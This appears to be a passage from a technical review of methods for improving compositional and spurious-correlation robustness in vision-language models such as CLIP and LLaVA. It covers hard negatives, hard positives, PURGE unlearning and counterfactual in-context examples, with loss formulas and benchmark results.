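NegCLIP does this with captions alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made an altered copy of each caption by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases, and added the copies to the batch as hard negatives. A batch of $N$ images then has $2N$ captions. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $s^-_{ij}$ for its similarity to the altered copy of caption $j$. The first half of CLIP's loss, in which each image looks for its caption, becomes

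$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}\left(e^{\tau s_{ij}}+e^{\tau s^-_{ij}}\right)}$$

The other half of the loss, which matches each caption to its image, stays the same because no image in the batch fits an altered caption. NegCLIP's batches also include unedited photographs that closely resemble the ones already there, each with its own caption and an altered copy of that caption.

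The text encoder can greatly reduce this loss without using the image. For example, a photograph's caption might be "a yellow banana and a red strawberry", and the altered copy "a red banana and a yellow strawberry", which describes something people rarely see. If CLIP gives the photograph a similarity of 0.30 with both captions, the loss for choosing between them at a scale of 100 is log 2, or 0.69. If the text encoder then learns to move odd captions away from all images, so that the altered caption scores 0.25 with every picture, the loss drops to 0.007. The model now picks the right caption but still can't tell from the image which fruit is red.

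### Adding the picture that fits the wrong caption

A second picture, with a red banana and a yellow strawberry, makes this trick expensive. Number the ordinary picture and caption 1 and the odd ones 2. In a batch of just these two pairs, CLIP's usual loss is

$$L=-\tfrac14\big[\ell(s_{11}-s_{12})+\ell(s_{22}-s_{21})+\ell(s_{11}-s_{21})+\ell(s_{22}-s_{12})\big]$$

where $\ell(d)=\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau d}}$. The four differences are the same four comparisons that make up Winoground's group score. If the text encoder still gives the odd caption 0.25 with both pictures, the second picture prefers the wrong caption, and the loss is 1.60. A model that scored all four combinations equally would have a loss of only 0.69.

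Penalizing captions alone cannot work here. If each similarity is the sum of a number for the picture and a number for the caption, $s_{ij}=a_i+b_j$, then $s_{11}+s_{22}$ always equals $s_{12}+s_{21}$, but passing the first two comparisons requires the first sum to be larger. The model therefore has to use something about how the picture and the caption fit together, though not necessarily the colour of the fruit.

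The two pairs must also be in the same batch. If a random draw separates them, each is just another picture with a caption.

*TripletCLIP* (2024) trains on hard negative image-text pairs of this kind. *CounterCurate* (2024) fine-tunes both CLIP and LLaVA on generated pictures with changes such as objects trading places. *VisMin* likewise fine-tunes CLIP and a generative VLM, Idefics2, on minimally edited pictures. For a generative VLM, the pair usually becomes a question with a different answer for each picture, and training raises the probability of the right answer.

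### Better scores on the same kind of test

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 with hard negatives for five epochs on MS-COCO's training images. They also fine-tuned CLIP on the same images without the hard negatives, so the effect of the negatives is easy to isolate.

| Test | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled MS-COCO captions | 46% | 36% | 86% |
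| Shuffled Flickr captions | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| ARO, relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| ARO, attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |

NegCLIP improved most over ordinary fine-tuning on the tests where the image matters least. It gained 41 points on the shuffled Flickr captions, 18 on relations and 6 on attributes, and BLIP's scores with noise instead of images follow the same order. This is what one would expect if much of the training taught NegCLIP to recognise altered captions, and the SugarCrepe results for hard negatives also suggest this.

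Le and colleagues did a similar experiment with edited images. They withheld 30% of the pairs in COCO-Counterfactuals for testing, and trained CLIP, BridgeTower and Flava either on the rest or on an equal number of ordinary MS-COCO photographs. CLIP's average over six retrieval scores on the withheld pairs rose from 71.3% to 77.0% with ordinary photographs and to 83.1% with edited pairs. For all three models, training on ordinary photographs gave about half the improvement that training on edited pairs did.

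The other half may not all be due to the edits. Stable Diffusion generated both the training and the held-out images, so the models may partly have adapted to its style. Stable Diffusion images of unedited captions would be a useful third condition.

### Captions that change without changing meaning

If every altered caption in training is wrong, a model can learn that alteration itself is a bad sign. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this with hard positives, which are captions that someone has changed slightly without changing the meaning. They give an example with a photograph of brown grass:

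| Caption | CLIP | After training on hard negatives | After training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (wrong) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (reworded) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP wrongly gives a higher score to the caption with blue grass than to the one with brown grass. Training on hard negatives corrects this error, but the model then gives the lowest score of all to a rewording that keeps the correct meaning.

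Their test set has 56,191 cases, each with one image and three such captions. In about half, the rewording replaces a word ("next to" becomes "near"). In the others, it swaps two phrases, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". A model passes the older tests if it ranks the original caption above the wrong one. To pass the stricter version, it must also rank the reworded caption above the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues call a model brittle on a case if it ranks the wrong caption between the two right ones. The table covers the cases with replaced words.

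| Model | Original beats wrong | Both right captions beat wrong | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Humans | 97% | 97% | 0% |

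SVLC and DAC-LLM are earlier fine-tuned versions of CLIP, trained on hard negatives with replaced words. DAC-LLM scores 26 points above CLIP on the usual measure, but only 2 points above it when the measure also includes harmless rewordings. On average, it gave the wrong captions a similarity of 0.134 and the harmless rewordings 0.131.

The drop between the first two columns is a poor measure of this problem, though, because even random scores drop by 16.7 points. Brittleness is a better measure, and it makes the objection strong for SVLC and DAC-LLM but fairly weak for NegCLIP. NegCLIP was slightly less brittle than CLIP on replaced words and somewhat more brittle on reversed phrases (26.4% against 21.7%). Across seven fine-tuned models and both kinds of rewording, brittleness rose in 10 of 14 comparisons. Most of the models still beat CLIP on the stricter test, so they learned more from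 hard negatives than to reject altered text.

A few of the rewordings are also rather stilted ("white horse within field", "ebony socks"), and the change from "in" to "within" makes up over a fifth of the replaced-word cases. A model could score these captions low because the words are unusual, though people had little trouble with them.

Fine-tuning also lowered the scores of correct captions. DAC-LLM's average similarity for original captions was 0.160, compared with CLIP's 0.234. The drop matters when software applies a fixed cut-off, though not when a model only ranks captions. The filter used to build COCO-Counterfactuals, for instance, required a similarity of at least 0.2, which is above DAC-LLM's average for correct captions.

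The proposed fix is to train on harmless changes too. Kamath and colleagues had Llama 2 reword the 591,753 captions in MS-COCO's training set and paired each original with one rewording and one wrong caption. Their loss adds two terms to CLIP's usual one. The first penalises a high score for the wrong caption, and the second penalises treating the original and the rewording differently. On the stricter test, accuracy rose from 55.7% with hard negatives alone to 58.0% for replaced words, and from 60.5% to 61.1% for reversed phrases. Brittleness fell by 4.1 and 2.2 points respectively. The gains are small, and the models remain about 40 points below people.

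The repair also transfers poorly to other kinds of change. A model trained only on reversed phrases scored 51.6% on replaced words, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on both. Models seem to generalize from one kind of change to others when they learn to reject it, but not when they learn to accept it.

### Other kinds of test

*TripletCLIP* tested its models on SugarCrepe, which it had not used for training. Its models, trained on CC3M and CC12M (web collections of roughly 3 and 12 million image-text pairs), scored 6.3% to 10.9% higher than NegCLIP and LaCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on rewritten captions. They also beat NegCLIP++, which trains on better wrong captions written by a language model, but without matching images. That comparison is the most direct evidence here that the added images help. On this test only, the results were comparable to those of a larger model trained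 on a billion pairs.

Other evidence of transfer is weaker. Training on ColorSwap's pairs, for example, barely improved CLIP's score on Winoground. Le and colleagues tested transfer to ordinary photographs rather than to other edited images. When they replaced half of 13,928 real training pairs with edited ones, CLIP's average retrieval score on Flickr photographs was 89.05%, compared with 89.06% for real pairs only. A larger mixture of 34,820 pairs reached 89.53%, a significant difference over 25 runs. But this mixture added nearly 21,000 edited pairs to about as many real pairs as the real-only set had, so the gain could come from having more data.

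The classification results show more clearly what the model learned from the edited pairs. Le and colleagues counted how often the changed nouns matched the classes in six datasets. On CIFAR-100, which had 3,446 matches, the model trained on the half-and-half mixture scored 2.5 points higher than the original CLIP. On Food101, which had 28, it scored 1.0 point lower. Across all six datasets and three mixtures, the correlation between matches and gains was 0.52. The model apparently improved on the kinds of object that were changed in the training pairs, rather than becoming more sensitive to small differences in general.

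### General accuracy

Three of the studies report ImageNet accuracy for the same base model, CLIP ViT-B/32, before and after training.

| Study | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning on MS-COCO | Fine-tuning with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Kamath and colleagues | 63.3% | 53.2% | 50.4% (hard negatives), 49.9% (both kinds) |
| Le and colleagues | 59.3% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

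The starting scores differ because they come from different testing methods. The 63.3% and 59.3% are zero-shot results. NegCLIP's starting score of 75% is too high for this model without training on ImageNet, so it probably comes from a classifier fitted to CLIP's features. Such a classifier learns the classes afresh and doesn't depend on the match between image and text embeddings, so it can score well even if that match has been damaged. The evidence that NegCLIP loses little general accuracy is therefore weaker than it appears.

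The loss of 13 points in the second row is serious for anyone using the model for classification. Kamath and colleagues say the model keeps its overall performance, which is roughly true compared with ordinary fine-tuning but not with the original CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning on MS-COCO is enough to cause most of this loss. Le and colleagues avoided it, perhaps because they used only a few tens of thousands of pairs, while Kamath and colleagues made five passes over all 591,753 captions. The model trained on both kinds of change did improve at retrieval, ranking the right MS-COCO caption first for 65.0% of photographs, up from 50.1%.

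Blending the new weights with the old ones, as in *They're All Doctors*, can limit this kind of loss.

### Unlearning a link between an object and its setting

Hard negatives train a model to detect a difference, but a model that reports a fork whenever a picture shows a plate needs to stop using a correlation it has already learned. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, from August 2026, addresses this problem with a method called PURGE, which sorts pictures into a set whose answers the model should keep and a set whose answers it should forget.

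There are three ways to sort the pictures into examples where the model should keep answering "yes" and examples where it should forget that answer. PURGE-D separates the object from the background, keeping "yes" for the object alone and forgetting "yes" for the background alone. PURGE-H removes objects, asks the model about both versions, and sorts the pictures by whether it answered correctly. PURGE-M looks for photographs that show an object without a cue that often accompanies it, or the cue without the object. A language model suggests the cues, and a detector finds them. If the object is a fork and the cue is a plate, the model being trained keeps "yes" for forks without plates and forgets "yes" for plates without forks.

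The simplest way to forget an answer is to train the model to make it less likely. But cutting its probability from 1% to 0.1% then earns as much as cutting it from 100% to 10%, so training never has a reason to stop and can damage the rest of the model. The version that mostly worked best, negative preference optimisation, compares the model with its original self:

$$L=-\log P_\theta(y_r)+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\log\left[1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y_f)}{P_{\theta_0}(y_f)}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

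Here $y_r$ is an answer to keep, $y_f$ an answer to forget, $\theta_0$ the original model, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are settings. The loss averages each term over its own set. With $\beta=1$, cutting the forgotten answer to a tenth of its original probability lowers the logarithm from 0.69 to 0.10. The next tenfold cut lowers it by 0.09, so the forgetting term affects training less as the answer becomes less likely.

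The table shows PURGE-M's results on three generative VLMs. The first column is accuracy in the worst of four groups (object present or absent, cue present or absent) on the researchers' own test. The next two come from Causal-HalBench, which swaps one object in a photograph for an unlikely one.

| Model | Worst group | Fall in recognition of the companion after the swap | New object missed | POPE, random version |
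|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 32.0% → 60.1% | 4.5 → 1.7 points | 12.9% → 3.2% | 67.2% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 46.3% → 62.8% | 3.5 → 0.7 points | 7.4% → 1.2% | 79.1% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.5% → 59.2% | 5.1 → 3.2 points | 11.6% → 4.3% | 79.9% → 91.6% |

Causal-HalBench is a reasonable test of transfer because other researchers designed its edits. But its photographs come from MS-COCO, as do those in POPE and PURGE's training data, so they resemble the images used in training.

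Training on PURGE-M's pictures does not appear to have taught LLaVA a new shortcut, though in principle it could have. A model trained only on forks without plates and plates without forks might learn that a plate means there is no fork. But LLaVA recognised 54.5% of the objects present in POPE's photographs before the training and 96.2% after it, and most of those objects appear alongside the things they usually appear with.

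A bigger worry is that LLaVA 1.6 starts at only 67.2% on POPE's random version, while its predecessor, LLaVA 1.5, scored 87.8% in another study. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to answer yes-or-no questions in the expected way. On MM-SpuBench, a test of spurious cues, what seems to be the same trained LLaVA scores 71.9% in one of the paper's tables and 78.3% in another.

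The researchers checked for new errors by comparing the models' answers before and after training. On MM-SpuBench, 464 of 2,400 answers went from wrong to right and 18 went from right to wrong, which is encouraging. But the benchmarks for these generative models all concern hallucination, grounding or misleading context, so they don't measure whether the models still read charts or solve diagram problems as well as before.

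The same method works on a contrastive model. The original CLIP ResNet-50 averaged 90.8% accuracy on Waterbirds, but only 44.9% on its worst combination of bird and background. Ordinary fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy to 77.1% but lowered the average to 81.3%. PURGE-M reached 79.6% in the worst group and kept the average at 90.9%, so it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.5 points in the worst group and 9.6 points on average.

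### Learning to recognise the edits

If the ordinary picture in a training pair is a photograph and the edited one is generated, a model can satisfy all four comparisons in the loss by matching natural captions to photographs and odd captions to generated pictures, without looking at the fruit. Learning this shortcut may even improve its results on some tests. SugarCrepe's pictures are all photographs and ChatGPT wrote its wrong captions, so a model that has learned to associate a language model's style with generated pictures would tend to reject those captions. This could account for part of *TripletCLIP*'s gain. The shortcut doesn't help on Winoground, where people wrote both captions and both pictures are photographs, and *TripletCLIP* reports consistent results there too.

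COCO-Counterfactuals used Stable Diffusion to generate both images in each pair. Traces of generation appear in both, so a model mostly can't use them to work out which caption is right.

PURGE offers a more direct check, because PURGE-M trains on unedited photographs. The researchers asked about absent objects in three kinds of picture. The figures are the share of questions where the model wrongly said the object was there.

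| Pictures without the object | Before training | PURGE-D | PURGE-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 61.2% | 12.3% | 21.4% |
| Object removed by inpainting | 64.8% | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| Photographs with a misleading cue | 56.0% | 14.9% | 19.8% |

PURGE-M cut errors on inpainted pictures by about two-thirds without training on any, so recognising traces of inpainting can't explain its success. PURGE-D did better than PURGE-M on both inpainted pictures and ordinary photographs, so its advantage is more likely to come from a stronger tendency to answer "no" than from recognising traces of editing. It includes extra training on "no" answers, and with it LLaVA recognised 89.9% of the objects present in POPE, compared with 96.2% with PURGE-M.

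### Contrasting photographs in the prompt

Ordinary photographs can also supply the contrast without any training. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) put them in the prompt as solved examples in *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*. Given a picture of a bird, the VLM names the features that determine the species, such as a striped belly, and writes a caption that changes one of them. CLIP then searches a labelled collection for the photograph that best fits the new caption. The VLM sees 16 such examples and 16 that resemble the original picture.

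Gemma3-4B reached 72.0% accuracy on CUB, a set of bird photographs, compared with 65.4% when all 32 examples were chosen for resemblance. The larger Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed no gain, scoring 82.2% both ways. The weights don't change, so general accuracy suffers no lasting loss, but the examples can still lower accuracy while they are in use. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 75.8% with no examples and 72.9% with these.

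The retrieved photographs are only loosely counterfactual. A bird with a plain belly will usually also differ from the first bird in pose, lighting and background. Because CLIP has trouble matching attributes to objects, it may well return a bird with a striped wing. Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test questions, so it is still unclear whether such examples make a model less dependent on the background.
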